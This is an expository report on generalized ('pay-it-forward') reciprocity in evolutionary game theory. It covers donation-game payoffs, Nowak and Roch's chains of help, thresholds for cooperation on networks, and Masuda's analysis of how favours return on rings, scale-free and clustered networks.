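# Generalized reciprocity on networks: when helping because you were helped sustains cooperation, and when it fails

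## The rule, the game and what counts as success

Generalized reciprocity is the rule that an agent helps whomever it meets next because somebody has helped it. *The Role of Multiplex Network Structure in Cooperation through Generalized Reciprocity* (Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, 2018) states it as "help anyone if helped by someone". Biologists, sociologists and physicists study the rule as a possible reason why people and animals help strangers who will probably never repay them. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* (Tsvetkova and Macy, 2014) describes a case from a drive-through restaurant in Winnipeg in December 2012. A customer paid for the next customer's coffee, that person paid for the one behind, and another 226 customers did the same.

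An agent that follows the rule never checks whether the recipient has helped anyone. Some recipients will not pass the help on, and they will end up better off than those who do. Whether help can survive among agents that care only about their own gains depends on how often they meet, who meets whom, and how they revise their behaviour.

### The donation game

Researchers usually pose the problem as a donation game, in which one agent gives up an amount c so that another gains a larger benefit b. Let b be 3 and c be 1. Two agents meet once, and each decides whether to help without knowing the other's choice. If both help, each gains 3, gives up 1 and ends with 2. If both refuse, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other with 3.

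If the other agent helps, refusing brings 3 and helping brings 2. If the other agent refuses, refusing brings 0 and helping brings −1. Refusing is better by exactly the cost of helping in both cases, which is why Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, calls it the dominating strategy. Yet each act of help gives the recipient 3 and takes only 1 from the helper. *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (2009) gives the rise in the average payoff of a population of N agents as (b − c)/N per act, or 0.25 for a population of eight. This conflict between individual and collective interest is a social dilemma. A self-interested agent has a reason to help only if helping now changes what it receives later, which is impossible in a single encounter.

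### Three forms of reciprocity

Reciprocity connects one encounter to the next. Suppose Ana has a chance to help Ben, and they both know Chloe.

| Form | Ana helps Ben because | What Ana must remember | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | Ben helped Ana | How each partner treated her | Tit-for-tat, in its simplest version |
| Reputation-based reciprocity | Ben helped Chloe | How each possible recipient treated other people | Downstream reciprocity; often just "indirect reciprocity" |
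| Generalized reciprocity | Chloe helped Ana | Whether someone helped her recently | Upstream reciprocity, pay-it-forward reciprocity, upstream tit-for-tat |

The rules can conflict. Suppose Ben refused to help either Ana or Chloe last week, and Chloe helped Ana this morning. Ana would then help Ben under generalized reciprocity but refuse under the other two rules.

Tsvetkova and Macy point out that the order of events helps distinguish generalized reciprocity from reputation-based reciprocity. If Chloe helps Ana and Ana then helps Ben, Ana is responding to help she has received, which is generalized reciprocity. If Ana helps Ben first and Chloe then helps Ana as a reward, the reciprocity is reputation-based, and Ana may well have helped Ben in the hope of such a reward. An observer who sees who helped whom, but not when or why, cannot tell the two apart.

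Generalized reciprocity is much the easiest of the three kinds of reciprocity to carry out. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, point out that it requires no recognition of individuals, only the memory of an anonymous good experience. Direct reciprocity requires an agent to remember how each partner behaved. Kettler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to recall the behaviour of five, ten or fifteen partners and got between 10 and 24% of it wrong, with more errors as the number of partners grew. Reputation-based reciprocity requires an agent to learn about encounters it took no part in, through observation or gossip, and either can mislead.

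Generalized reciprocity takes less memory than keeping a record of other agents, but it gives an agent no way to single out defectors, which accept help and never give it. In this report, "reciprocator" always means a follower of generalized reciprocity. When a defector refuses to help a reciprocator, the reciprocator can only refuse the next agent it meets, which may be blameless.

The rule as stated also leaves open who gives first. If everyone waits for help before giving any, nobody ever gives. In some models, every reciprocator makes one opening gift. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) instead lets a player's strategy include the probability of treating a stranger as good before any experience. How a model starts the giving affects its results, because a reciprocator that starts chains of help gives up payoff it would keep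 if it only passed help on.

### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from the study of generalized exchange, in which members of a group both give and receive, though not necessarily to and from the same person. A famous example from anthropology is the Kula, a trading ring among islands off eastern New Guinea in which shell necklaces travel clockwise and armshells travel the other way. Tsvetkova and Macy count it among the three best documented natural cases, along with kinship relations among aboriginal tribes and the support networks of low-income black women. They warn that all three involve very small communities, where people may have given because they expected a reward.

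In sociology, the first detailed description of generalized exchange was Ekeh's *Social Exchange Theory* (1974), according to AcaWiki's *Generalized exchange and social dilemmas*. The page summarizes a 1993 paper in which Toshio Yamagishi and Karen Cook treated generalized exchange as a social dilemma and tested it on groups of four. Participants cooperated more when each gave to one specific other person than when all contributed to a common pool. In *Roots of reciprocity*, Simpson, Harrell and colleagues (2017) name generalized and reputation-based reciprocity as the two broad processes behind such systems. They argue that a theory of these systems must explain why people do not just take without giving back.

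Biologists came to the subject through Richard Alexander, whose *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) described a cycle in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such cycles in 1989 and, according to Sigmund, found them fragile because help returns so indirectly that any one member can break the cycle. Their main finding was that only short cycles are likely to last. Most of the mathematics in this field descends from their model.

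The terminology is not consistent. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* uses "indirect reciprocity" for every exchange that goes beyond a pair, with generalized reciprocity as one variety. Pal and colleagues use "indirect" only for the reputation-based kind. In economic anthropology, "generalized reciprocity" has a different meaning. *Types of reciprocity* attributes to Marshall Sahlins (1972) a usage that covers sharing, altruism and the pure gift, and does not require the giver to have received anything first.

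### Networks in five terms

Boyd and Richerson placed their agents on a ring, where each could help only the next agent. Real populations have messier patterns of contact, which researchers describe as networks. A network is a set of agents with a link between any two that can interact.

An example network has eight people and nine links between those who know each other. Ana, Ben and Chloe all know one another, as do Dev, Eli and Fay. Chloe also knows Dev, Gil and Hana. Gil and Hana each know only Chloe.

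A person's degree is their number of neighbours. Gil's degree is 1, Ana's is 2, Dev's is 3 and Chloe's is 5. The average is 2.25, so Chloe is a hub, and the spread from 1 to 5 is a small example of degree heterogeneity. If the same eight people stood in a circle and knew only the person on either side, everyone would have degree 2 and there would be no heterogeneity.

Clustering measures how often two neighbours of a person are also neighbours of each other. Ana's only two neighbours, Ben and Chloe, know each other, so her clustering is 1. Chloe has five neighbours, who make ten possible pairs. Only Ana and Ben know each other, so Chloe's clustering is 0.1. Triangles raise clustering, and researchers are interested in them because they are the shortest route by which help can return to the giver through a third person.

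Community structure is a property of the whole network. Chloe and the four people around her have five links among themselves, the other three people have three, and one link, between Chloe and Dev, joins the two groups. Help that starts with Eli can reach Ana only if both Dev and Chloe pass it on.

In the 2009 model of upstream reciprocity, an agent that passes help on picks one of its neighbours at random with equal probability. Chloe has five neighbours, so she would choose Gil one time in five. Gil's only neighbour is Chloe, so any help he passes on after she helps him goes back to her, even though he remembers nothing about her. The shape of the network alone can therefore produce what looks like direct reciprocity. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, expects cooperation to be even harder where help can travel along a link in only one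 direction, since such networks generally leave less room for these direct returns.

### Holding out and taking over

The question "Does generalized reciprocity sustain cooperation?" can mean two things. One is whether an agent can gain by defecting when everyone else reciprocates. An agent that stops helping keeps everything it would have given away, but less help then circulates, and the agent eventually receives less itself. If it loses more than it keeps, no agent has a reason to stop helping, and full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

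Success can also mean that reciprocators spread in a population of defectors. A lone reciprocator receives no help, and if it helps first, it is worse off than everyone around it. Reciprocators can spread only if they are numerous enough, or meet one another often enough, for the help they exchange to make up for what they lose to defectors.

In a simple model from *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026), reciprocators earn less than defectors when anyone may meet anyone. Let x be the share of reciprocators in a very large population, the rest being defectors, and let h be the share of reciprocators who currently feel grateful and therefore help. Helping gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper. A reciprocator earns xbh − ch on average from an encounter, and a defector earns xbh. Both receive the same help because nobody can tell them apart,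 but only reciprocators give any. With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 0.5, reciprocators earn 0.7 each and defectors earn 1.2 when 80% of the population are reciprocators. When 10% are, they earn −0.35 and 0.15. The gap is 0.5 at any mixture. Dubey and Chakraborty hold h fixed, which is artificial because gratitude ought to become less common as help becomes rare. A lower h would narrow the gap without closing it.

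*The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023) also concludes that, in evolutionary game theory in general, natural selection can favour reputation-based reciprocity, but no known mechanism supports the generalized kind. Masuda's survey of earlier models includes cases where cooperation did appear, but nearly all of them added something to the bare rule, such as a small population, movement between groups, a tendency for similar players to meet, or some direct reciprocity.

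Pal and colleagues found that generalized reciprocity can pass the test against one defector and still fail to spread. In their model, pairs of players drawn at random from a population meet repeatedly. Full cooperation through generalized reciprocity can be an equilibrium whenever the chance that a pair will meet again exceeds c/b, which is one third in the running example. Yet when simulated players copied successful strategies, generalized reciprocity led to defection even when that chance was 99%.

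Part of the reason is that the equilibrium allows little forgiveness. With 50 players, b = 3, c = 1 and a 99% chance of meeting again, Pal and colleagues' formulas show that players using direct reciprocity can answer up to about 66% of refusals with help before defection becomes advantageous. The limit is about 4% for players using generalized reciprocity. Although an equilibrium exists, a population that starts elsewhere is unlikely to reach it.

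### How agents change their minds

Each of these results also assumes something about how agents change their strategy. Gil, from the earlier example, follows generalized reciprocity and has Chloe as his only neighbour.

Gil might calculate his best reply. He would hold everyone else's rule fixed, work out his total payoff if he kept helping and if he stopped, and choose the option with the larger total. He would have to know the network, the others' rules and how long the game is likely to last. Boyd and Richerson's test against a single defector and Masuda's extension of it to networks both assume this kind of agent.

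Gil might instead imitate Chloe, adopting her strategy if she earned more than he did. This requires no foresight, but it can mislead him, because Chloe has five neighbours and may earn more for that reason alone. Models of biological evolution work in much the same way, with reproduction in place of copying.

Finally, Gil might learn from his own payoffs, without seeing anyone else's, by repeating actions that have rewarded him well and dropping those that haven't. This is difficult because giving lowers his payoff at once, while any return may come several encounters later and from someone else. Stojkoski and colleagues study a related process, also without imitation, in which an agent becomes more willing to help as its accumulated payoff rises. In the long run, no agent in their model keeps losing. This is a much better outcome than Pal and colleagues found under imitation, but every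 agent in the model adjusts by the same rule, so the result isn't tested against committed defectors.

Models differ on whether hubs help cooperation. Masuda found that networks with hubs support less cooperation than networks of equal degree when agents calculate their best reply. In earlier models where strategies spread by evolution, including one of generalized reciprocity, hubs promoted cooperation. Results can also vary when agents imitate. In Dubey and Chakraborty's simulations, which add reputation-based reciprocators to the population, either the different types of agent coexisted or the reputation-based reciprocators took over, depending on whether agents' experiences and reputations changed across the whole population at once or only locally.

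## Following a chain of help and adding up its payoffs

In *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude* (2007), Martin Nowak and Sebastien Roch followed chains of help through a population and added up each agent's gains and losses. Two probabilities, q and p, describe each agent in their model. Once per round, an agent can start a chain by helping someone unprompted, which it does with probability q. When it receives help, it passes help on with probability p. Each act lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. The chain ends when a recipient helps nobody, and it may reach the same agent several times before then.

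Suppose everyone who receives help passes it on with probability p = 0.8. A chain starts with one act of help. A second follows with probability 0.8, a third with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. The average number of acts in a chain is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p), which is 5 here and would be 10 if p were 0.9. An agent that starts a chain with probability q each round sets off q/(1 − p) acts per round on average, which Nowak and Roch call the agent's cooperativity.

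*Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* compares four strategies. The values below use the paper's p = 0.8, chosen so that chains do not run forever.

| Strategy | Starts chains (q) | Passes help on (p) | Cooperativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classical cooperator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Passer-on | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generous cooperator | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |

Passers-on and generous cooperators are both reciprocators, but passers-on have a cooperativity of zero because they never start a chain.

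These chains never branch, because a recipient helps at most one other agent each time it is helped. *'Misdirected and unreasonable' acts of kindness can have significant consequences* (Zyga, 2007) introduces Nowak and Roch's work with a story in which kindness could spread more widely than the model allows. A man tips a taxi driver generously and hopes that the driver will then be kind to as many as 100 passengers that day, each of whom will be kind to someone else.

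### Why defectors win when anyone can meet anyone

In one example, half the agents in a very large population are generous cooperators with p = 0.8, half are defectors, and every helper picks its recipient at random. The average q is 0.5 and the average p is 0.4, so the average agent receives 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83 acts of help per round. As in Dubey and Chakraborty's model, defectors receive as much help as generous cooperators, and the two types differ only in how much they give.

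In each round, a generous cooperator starts one chain and passes on 80% of the 0.83 acts it receives, for a total of 1.67 acts. With b = 5 and c = 1, a defector earns 5 × 0.83 = 4.17 per round and a generous cooperator earns 4.17 − 1.67 = 2.50.

If b rises to 100, the payoffs become 83.33 and 81.67, and the gap is still 1.67. In general, if I is the number of acts each agent receives, an agent earns bI − c(q + pI). The bI term is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we subtract one agent's payoff from another's, and no benefit, however large, can put generous cooperators ahead.

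Generous cooperators still earn less than defectors when they make up 90% of the population. Each agent then receives 3.21 acts of help per round. Generous cooperators earn 12.50, five times as much as before, but defectors earn 16.07. The gap has more than doubled because generous cooperators receive more help and therefore pass more on. If agents copy whoever earns more, defectors take over the population and everyone earns 0, whereas agents in a population of only generous cooperators would have earned 20 each.

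*Participation costs can suppress the evolution of upstream reciprocity* (Peña, Pestelacci and colleagues, 2011) shows that the argument applies to any two strategies in this model. Agents with the higher cooperativity give more often but receive the same amount, so they earn less. Generous cooperators who pass on 80% of the help they receive would lose to others who pass on 70%, who would in turn lose to others who pass on 60%.

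The benefit b cancels exactly only when the population is large. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the payoffs for N agents, i of whom are plain cooperators and none of whom pass help on. A cooperator can receive help from only i − 1 others, since it cannot help itself, while a defector can receive help from all i. A defector's payoff is therefore higher by c + b/(N − 1). With 11 agents, b = 5 and c = 1, the difference is 1.5 rather than 1, and it grows with b.

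### Letting some help go straight back

Nowak and Roch then added direct reciprocity. An agent that receives help returns it to the donor at once with probability r. Otherwise, it helps a random agent with probability p, as before. The agent now has to know who helped it last, but it still needs no record of anyone's past behaviour.

To see what direct returns are worth, set p to 0 for the moment, so that help only ever goes back and forth within a pair. Let b = 5, c = 1 and r = 0.4. An agent that opens an exchange with another reciprocator pays 1 and has a 40% chance of receiving 5 back. It may then return that help and receive some again. Over the whole exchange its expected gain is (rb − c)/(1 − r²), which is 1.19. This is positive whenever rb is greater than c, or equivalently when

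r > c/b.

In the example c/b is 0.2, so r = 0.4 is high enough. The condition resembles Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity, in which the chance of another encounter between the same two individuals must exceed c/b.

Each round, a reciprocator opens one exchange with a random agent. It gains 1.19 on average if the partner is a reciprocator and loses 1 if the partner is a defector. A reciprocator also does better than a defector when another reciprocator opens an exchange with it. Both receive the first gift of 5, but the reciprocator may return the help and keep the exchange going, which is worth another 0.4 × 1.19 = 0.48 on average. Reciprocators therefore gain 1.19 + 0.48 = 1.67 over defectors from dealing with one another, and lose 1 when they try to help a defector. If x is the share of reciprocators, they come out ahead when 1.67x is greater than 1 − x, or when x is above 0.375.

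This share is called the critical frequency. For any b, c and r it is

[c/(b − c)] · [(1 − r)/r].

With b = 5, c = 1 and r = 0.4, the formula gives (1/4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.375, as above. If r were 0.8, the critical frequency would be about 0.06. If r were exactly 0.2, it would be 1, and reciprocators would lose to defectors even if they made up almost the whole population. The critical frequency is below 1 exactly when r > c/b. A high enough r protects reciprocators once they are common, but a few reciprocators in a population of defectors still lose.

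The critical frequency does not depend on the probability p. Passing help on enlarges whatever advantage or disadvantage direct returns have already created. In the payoff formulas of Peña and colleagues, the payoff difference between reciprocators and defectors equals its value at p = 0 divided by 1 − xp. When half the population reciprocates, for instance, reciprocators lead by 0.33 at p = 0 and by 0.56 at p = 0.8. When 30% reciprocate, they trail by 0.20 at p = 0 and by 0.26 at p = 0.8.

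### How passing help on spreads

Nowak and Roch found that passing help on spreads even after reciprocators have taken over, when an agent could return favours to its donors and do nothing for strangers. Suppose everyone in a population starts chains and returns help with r = 0.4, but nobody passes help to third parties. With b = 5 and c = 1, each agent earns 6.67 per round. A single agent that behaves in the same way, but helps a stranger half the time when it does not return help to its donor, earns 7.36.

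The newcomer does better because each gift to a stranger starts another exchange, in which the stranger may return the favour. Giving lowers the newcomer's payoff by 1 and has a 40% chance of bringing back 5. If r were below 0.2, the same gift would lower the giver's payoff on average, and agents who passed help on would fall behind. So among agents with the same r, if r is above c/b, those with a higher p or a higher q do better, however common they are.

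Nowak and Roch, as Zyga reports, call generalized reciprocity in this model a by-product of direct reciprocity, and they write that it "can hitch-hike" on direct reciprocity. A random act of help pays off because the recipient may repay the donor. The argument does not require the help to travel round the population and return through a third party. If recipients cannot reach their donors again, as when the donor is anonymous, r is zero and the advantage disappears.

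Peña and colleagues obtain the same threshold without direct returns by assuming that agents meet their own type more often than chance. With probability σ, a recipient is of the helper's own type. Otherwise, the recipient is drawn at random from the population. The more cooperative strategy wins if σ is greater than c/b, which is 20% in the example. Unlike the result with direct returns, this one has no critical frequency, because even when reciprocators are rare, their help reaches other reciprocators more often than it would by chance. Biologists call this bias assortment, and a network can produce it without anyone choosing their partners.

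### Clusters of cooperators on a network

Agents on a network often copy the same neighbours they interact with, so a strategy tends to spread to nearby agents. Cooperators therefore end up next to other cooperators more often than they would in a mixed population. Nowak calls this advantage network reciprocity. Despite the name, it doesn't require agents to answer help with help, and cooperators can benefit even if they help all their neighbours unconditionally.

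In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied how large the benefit must be for selection to favour cooperation on networks where every agent has k neighbours. A cooperator gives up c for each neighbour to receive b, so a cooperator with i cooperating neighbours has a payoff of bi − ck. They placed a single cooperator at random among N − 1 defectors and calculated the chance that cooperation would eventually take over. By their definition, selection favours cooperation if this chance is higher than 1/N, the chance for a strategy with no effect on payoffs.

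In their main model, a random agent gives up its position at each step and its neighbours compete to fill it, with higher earners more likely to succeed. This is known as death–birth updating. Cooperation is favoured if

b/c > k.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty position. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has. The cooperator gains b from that extra neighbour but loses ck by helping all its own neighbours, so it is more likely to fill the position if b is greater than ck. With b = 5 and c = 1, this condition holds when agents have four neighbours but not when they have six.

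The threshold rises to k + 2 if agents can also keep their present strategy, so agents with four neighbours would need b/c above 6. Under this rule, called imitation updating, a randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with those of its neighbours and is more likely to adopt or keep a strategy that earns more. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain that defectors at the edge of a cluster of cooperators earn more than the cooperators beside them, and so are less likely to switch.

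Under a third update rule, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring replace a random neighbour. Selection then favours defectors at every value of b. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that only agents on the boundary between cooperators and defectors matter in this case, and the defector there has an extra source of help in the cooperator itself. To apply the condition for cooperation to a real population, one therefore needs to know how its members change their behaviour, as well as how many contacts they have.

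The rule is an approximation for large populations under weak selection, where the game only slightly affects who copies whom. In simulations of 100 and 500 agents, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c had to exceed k, but that this was not always enough. The rule fit the simulations better in the larger population, and worse where the number of neighbours varied around an average of ten.

Exact methods have since replaced the approximation in many cases. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, explain that the original derivation assumes an infinite population, equal degrees and no triangles. Newer methods, which trace strategies back to their common origins, can find the threshold for any network under weak selection. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, applied such methods to networks where links can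 differ in strength but every agent's links add up to the same total, and used an "effective degree" to capture the network's influence. The calculations are demanding, and Wang and colleagues report that the largest population in the literature has about 5,000 agents. When payoffs strongly affect imitation, researchers still rely mostly on simulations.

### Chains of help on a line

Nowak and Roch combined network reciprocity with generalized reciprocity by placing their agents on a line. Each agent has one neighbour on either side and chooses between them at random whenever it helps. Strategies spread by imitation updating. Without passing on, the threshold is 4, in agreement with Ohtsuki and colleagues' k + 2 for two neighbours. With passing on, as Peña and colleagues restate the result, generous cooperators win against both defectors and classical cooperators if b/c is greater than

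h(p) = (8 + 2p + 8√(1 − p²)) / (3 + 4p + √(1 − p²)).

For p = 0.8, the square root is 0.6. The numerator is 8 + 1.6 + 4.8 = 14.4 and the denominator is 3 + 3.2 + 0.6 = 6.8, so the threshold is about 2.12.

| Chance of passing help on (p) | Average acts per chain among generous cooperators | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.72 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.89 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.56 |
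| 1 | No limit | 10/7, or about 1.43 |

The threshold falls because help that starts inside a cluster tends to stay there for a while, moving back and forth between neighbours who all pass it on. Take a line with defectors on the left and generous cooperators on the right, and let p = 0.8, b = 3 and c = 1. The three agents nearest the boundary who take part in any help have these results in one round:

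| Agent | Acts received | Acts given | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector at the boundary | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Generous cooperator at the boundary | 1.88 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Next generous cooperator inside the cluster | 3.44 | 3.75 | 6.56 |

The boundary defector earns more than the cooperator beside it, just as in a mixed population. But the boundary cooperator also compares itself with the cooperator behind it, who earns 6.56, while the defector behind the boundary defector earns nothing. Under imitation updating with weak selection, the cluster tends to grow if three times the boundary cooperator's payoff, plus the payoff of the cooperator behind it, exceeds three times the boundary defector's payoff. Here the totals are 15.94 and 11.25, so the cluster grows. At b = 2 they would be 6.88 and 7.50, and it would shrink.

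A line is unusually favourable because a cluster has at most two ends, however many agents it contains. Peña and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents who copied their highest-earning neighbour, with p = 0.8 and c = 1. On a ring where each agent had two neighbours, the threshold was 2.95, higher than the 2.12 from the formula, which assumes a different way of copying. It rose to 4.01 when each agent had eight neighbours on the ring. When the eight neighbours were scattered at random across the network, defectors won at every benefit tested, up to 10. *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* attributes the contrast to the size of a cluster's boundary, which is small on a ring but large when links are random. Networks with hubs had the lowest threshold in these simulations.

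### If taking part has a price

A generous cooperator takes part in more interactions than a defector, both as a helper and, once there is some assortment, as a recipient. Peña and colleagues argue that Nowak and Roch's thresholds depend on this imbalance, because the original model includes no deduction for participation itself. They subtract an amount d from the payoffs of both the helper and the recipient for each act of help. The recipient may also lose something by taking part, such as the time spent being available to a donor.

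The fee reduces each benefit to b − d and raises each cost to c + d. The condition for direct returns becomes r > (c + d)/(b − d). In the example with b = 5 and c = 1, a fee of 1 raises the required r from 0.2 to 0.5, so r = 0.4 no longer suffices. On the line with p = 0.8, a fee of 0.5 raises the threshold for b/c from 2.12 to 3.68. If d is greater than (b − c)/2, an agent that receives help and passes it on has a net loss, and no amount of assortment can sustain generous cooperators.

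How agents measure payoffs when choosing whom to copy matters even more. Nowak and Roch compare total earnings. If agents instead copy whoever earns most per interaction, defectors always win, because they only receive help and so average b, the highest possible average. Peña and colleagues think this comparison is reasonable where people judge others by their typical results.

They also object that nobody in the model experiences a refusal. A defector ends the chain, but the agent it could have helped never learns that it was denied help, so only receiving help can influence what agents do next. In other models, an agent that is refused help refuses the next agent. Peña and colleagues cite a 2009 model of that kind by Daniel Rankin and Michael Taborsky, in which generalized reciprocity was not stable against both unconditional cooperators and defectors, even when agents tended to meet their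 own type.

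## Testing whether full cooperation survives one defector

Boyd and Richerson worked out when an agent on a ring gains nothing by being the first to stop helping, and Masuda extended their test to other networks. Agents in both models calculate their best reply, so thresholds for imitating agents, such as b/c > k, do not apply.

### A ring where help travels one way

In Boyd and Richerson's model, as Masuda sets it out, N agents stand in a ring and each can help only the next one. Every reciprocator helps at step 0, and after that helps only if it received help at the step before. After each step the game continues with probability w, so a payoff t steps ahead counts for wᵗ of its value.

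If everyone reciprocates, each agent receives b and pays c at every step. Its expected total is

(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w).

Now suppose that Ana defects. The agent after her gets nothing at step 0 and so gives nothing at step 1. The gap moves one place along the ring at each step, and at step N − 1 it reaches the agent who helps Ana. By then she has received help N − 1 times and paid nothing, but she will never receive help again. Her expected total is

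b(1 + w + … + wᴺ⁻²) = b(1 − wᴺ⁻¹)/(1 − w).

Full cooperation survives if the first total is larger than the second, which simplifies to

wᴺ⁻¹ > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, reciprocating is worth 20. Defecting is worth 5.7 in a ring of three, 18.4 in a ring of ten and 20.6 in a ring of twelve. The largest ring in which reciprocating is worth more than defecting has 11 agents.

| Agents on the ring (N) | b/c needed at w = 0.9 | b/c needed at w = 0.99 |
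|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 50 | About 175 | 1.64 |

With two agents, the condition is w > c/b, as in direct reciprocity. Each additional agent multiplies the required b/c by 1/w. This has little effect in a small ring, but in a large one it makes cooperation practically impossible unless the game is very long.

Masuda notes that w can also stand for reliability, the probability that a reciprocator helps when it should rather than failing by mistake. If Ana helps the next agent in a ring of 20 and each agent is 95% reliable, the chance that the other 19 all pass the help on and it returns to her is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

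### From the ring to any network

On a general network, a reciprocator may have several neighbours who give and several who could receive. In Masuda's version, every agent starts one unit of help long before the game begins, so by step 0 the help has settled into a steady flow. If links work in both directions, the amount passing through each agent is proportional to its degree. In the network of eight people from the first section, 8 units circulate. Chloe, who has five neighbours, receives and gives 2.22 units at each step, while Gil, who has one, receives and gives 0.44.

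A reciprocator divides whatever it received at the last step equally among its neighbours. It cannot tell which neighbour gave less than usual. If Dev is a reciprocator with neighbours Chloe, Eli and Fay, and Chloe defects, Dev receives less and cuts the gifts to all three by the same amount.

Masuda compares an agent's expected total if it reciprocates with its total if it gives nothing from step 0 onwards. Let P be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of agent i's giving that goes to agent j. Let Eᵢ be a matrix of zeros with a single 1 at position i on the diagonal, and let I be the identity matrix. Agent i has no reason to defect if

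the i-th entry of (row i of P) · [I − w(I − Eᵢ)P]⁻¹ is greater than c/b.

Masuda solves this condition numerically. It also has a simpler reading, which is not in Masuda's paper but follows from writing the inverse as a sum:

I + w(I − Eᵢ)P + w²[(I − Eᵢ)P]² + …

On average, dividing a gift equally among neighbours is the same as passing all of it to one neighbour picked at random. A favour therefore follows a random walk through the network. Row i of P gives the probabilities for its first move, away from agent i. Each factor of (I − Eᵢ)P adds another move and excludes routes that have already returned to i. The term with wᵗ is therefore wᵗ times the chance that the favour first returns to agent i on move t + 1.

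If T is the number of moves a favour takes to return to its giver, the whole sum is the expected value of wᵀ⁻¹, and the condition becomes

E[wᵀ⁻¹] > c/b.

The left side is the chance that a favour gets back to its giver before the game ends, since the game must continue T − 1 more times for the favour to arrive. A player who passes on a favour loses c and gets b back with that probability. On the one-way ring T is always N, which gives Boyd and Richerson's condition again.

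This comparison applies to each favour separately, so an agent that withholds only some of its help also gains nothing, as long as the condition holds.

### When everyone can help everyone

The return-time condition is easy to work out for a network in which everyone is linked to everyone. After Ana gives a favour away, whoever holds it passes it to her with probability 1/(N − 1). The chance that it reaches her before the game ends is

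w/((N − 1) − w(N − 2)),

and this must exceed c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition reduces to w > (N − 1)/(N + 1).

| Agents (N) | w needed if everyone is linked | w needed on a one-way ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| 200 | 0.990 | 0.994 |

Linking every agent to every other helps little, even though any agent can then return a favour directly. With 200 agents, the game must still last 100 steps on average, compared with 182 on the ring.

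Pal and colleagues' condition for players who meet at random has a similar form. The chance that a given pair will meet again must exceed c/b. The condition does not include population size because they measure this chance for each pair. A given pair meets less often in a larger population, so the whole game must last longer for that chance to stay the same.

As the population grows, players using generalized reciprocity can safely answer a smaller share of refusals with help. The formula that gave a limit of about 4% in the earlier example with 50 players gives about 50% with three players, 18% with ten and 1% with 200. Pal and colleagues also measured the share of all strategies that, if everyone else used them, would make unconditional help a player's best reply. This share fell sharply with population size for generalized reciprocity but stayed roughly constant for direct and reputation-based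 reciprocity.

### Masuda's five networks

Real social networks contain many triangles, so researchers had hoped that clustering would let generalized reciprocity work in large populations. Masuda tested this on five kinds of network, all with two-way links.

| Network | How it is built | Degrees | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular | Random links, the same number for each agent | Equal | Low |
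| Unrewired ring lattice | Each agent has links to its nearest neighbours on a circle | Equal | High |
| Rewired ring lattice | The same, but 5 or 10% of links have one end moved to a random agent | Nearly equal | High |
| Barabási–Albert | Agents join one at a time, usually linking to agents with many links | Very unequal | Low |
| Klemm–Eguíluz variant | Agents join one at a time, in a way that also creates triangles | Very unequal | High |

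The last two are scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many. Masuda compared all five networks first with 20 agents and an average degree of 4, then with 200 agents and an average degree of 6. For each network, Masuda calculated the lowest w at which no agent would gain by defecting.

Clustering only slightly lowered the required w. Both ring lattices needed a lower w than the random regular network, and the clustered scale-free network (Klemm–Eguíluz) needed a lower w than the unclustered one. Unequal degrees raised the required w by more than clustering lowered it. Even with its many triangles, the Klemm–Eguíluz network needed a considerably higher w than the random regular network, which had almost none.

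Masuda then varied the population size with c/b fixed at 1/3, generating 100 networks of each random type at each size. The required w rose towards 1 as the population grew, except on the unrewired ring lattice. In the random regular and Barabási–Albert networks, clustering also fell as the population grew, so either change could have raised the required w. In the rewired lattice and the Klemm–Eguíluz network, the required w rose even though clustering stayed almost constant, which suggests that population size itself was the cause.

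### Why triangles help so little

The return-time reading explains the weak effect of clustering. Hormann, Lambiotte and Cantwell (2024), in *An approximation for return time distributions of random walks on sparse networks*, derive the average time a random walker takes to return to an agent with k neighbours. In a connected network with m two-way links, it is

2m/k.

This result is known as Kac's formula. *Exact encounter times for many random walkers on regular and complex networks* (2009) explains it by marking each step of a very long walk with a 1 if the walker is at the chosen agent and a 0 otherwise. If one mark in 200 is a 1, the average gap between 1s must be 200 steps.

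When all N agents have the same degree, 2m equals Nk, and the average return time is N. Adding triangles can make some favours return sooner and others later, but the average stays the same.

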